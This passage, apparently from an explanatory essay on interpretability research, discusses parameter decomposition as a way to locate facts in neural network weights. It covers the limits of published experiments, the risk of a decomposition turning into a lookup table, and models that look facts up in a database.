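Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such parts without knowing the algorithm beforehand. In an example from Braun and colleagues, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many units and layers, yet the fact could still correspond to one component of the parameters. Removing that component should then affect only the inputs for which the network uses the fact.

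It is still a hypothesis that the algorithm inside a language model can be written down briefly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only two behaviours in detail, choosing pronouns and closing brackets, and their editing experiment changed emoticons, so they didn't show that anyone can remove a single fact cleanly. Removing supposedly unimportant components also caused damage, which suggests that the components are not fully separate.

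A decomposition could also create a false appearance of memorised facts. One could invent a separate component for every training example, chosen to produce the right output for that example alone. The result would match the network on all its training data, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Requiring that unused components can be removed in any combination rules this out, which is why the failures under attack matter.

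Developers can also keep facts separate from the start, as in language models that learn to look them up in a database. But those models still do everything else with ordinary weights, and much of what the weights encode may be a mass of minor rules, like those Lillicrap and Kording see in Go, rather than facts or a general algorithm. If so, moving the facts to a database would leave a smaller network that still has no short description.
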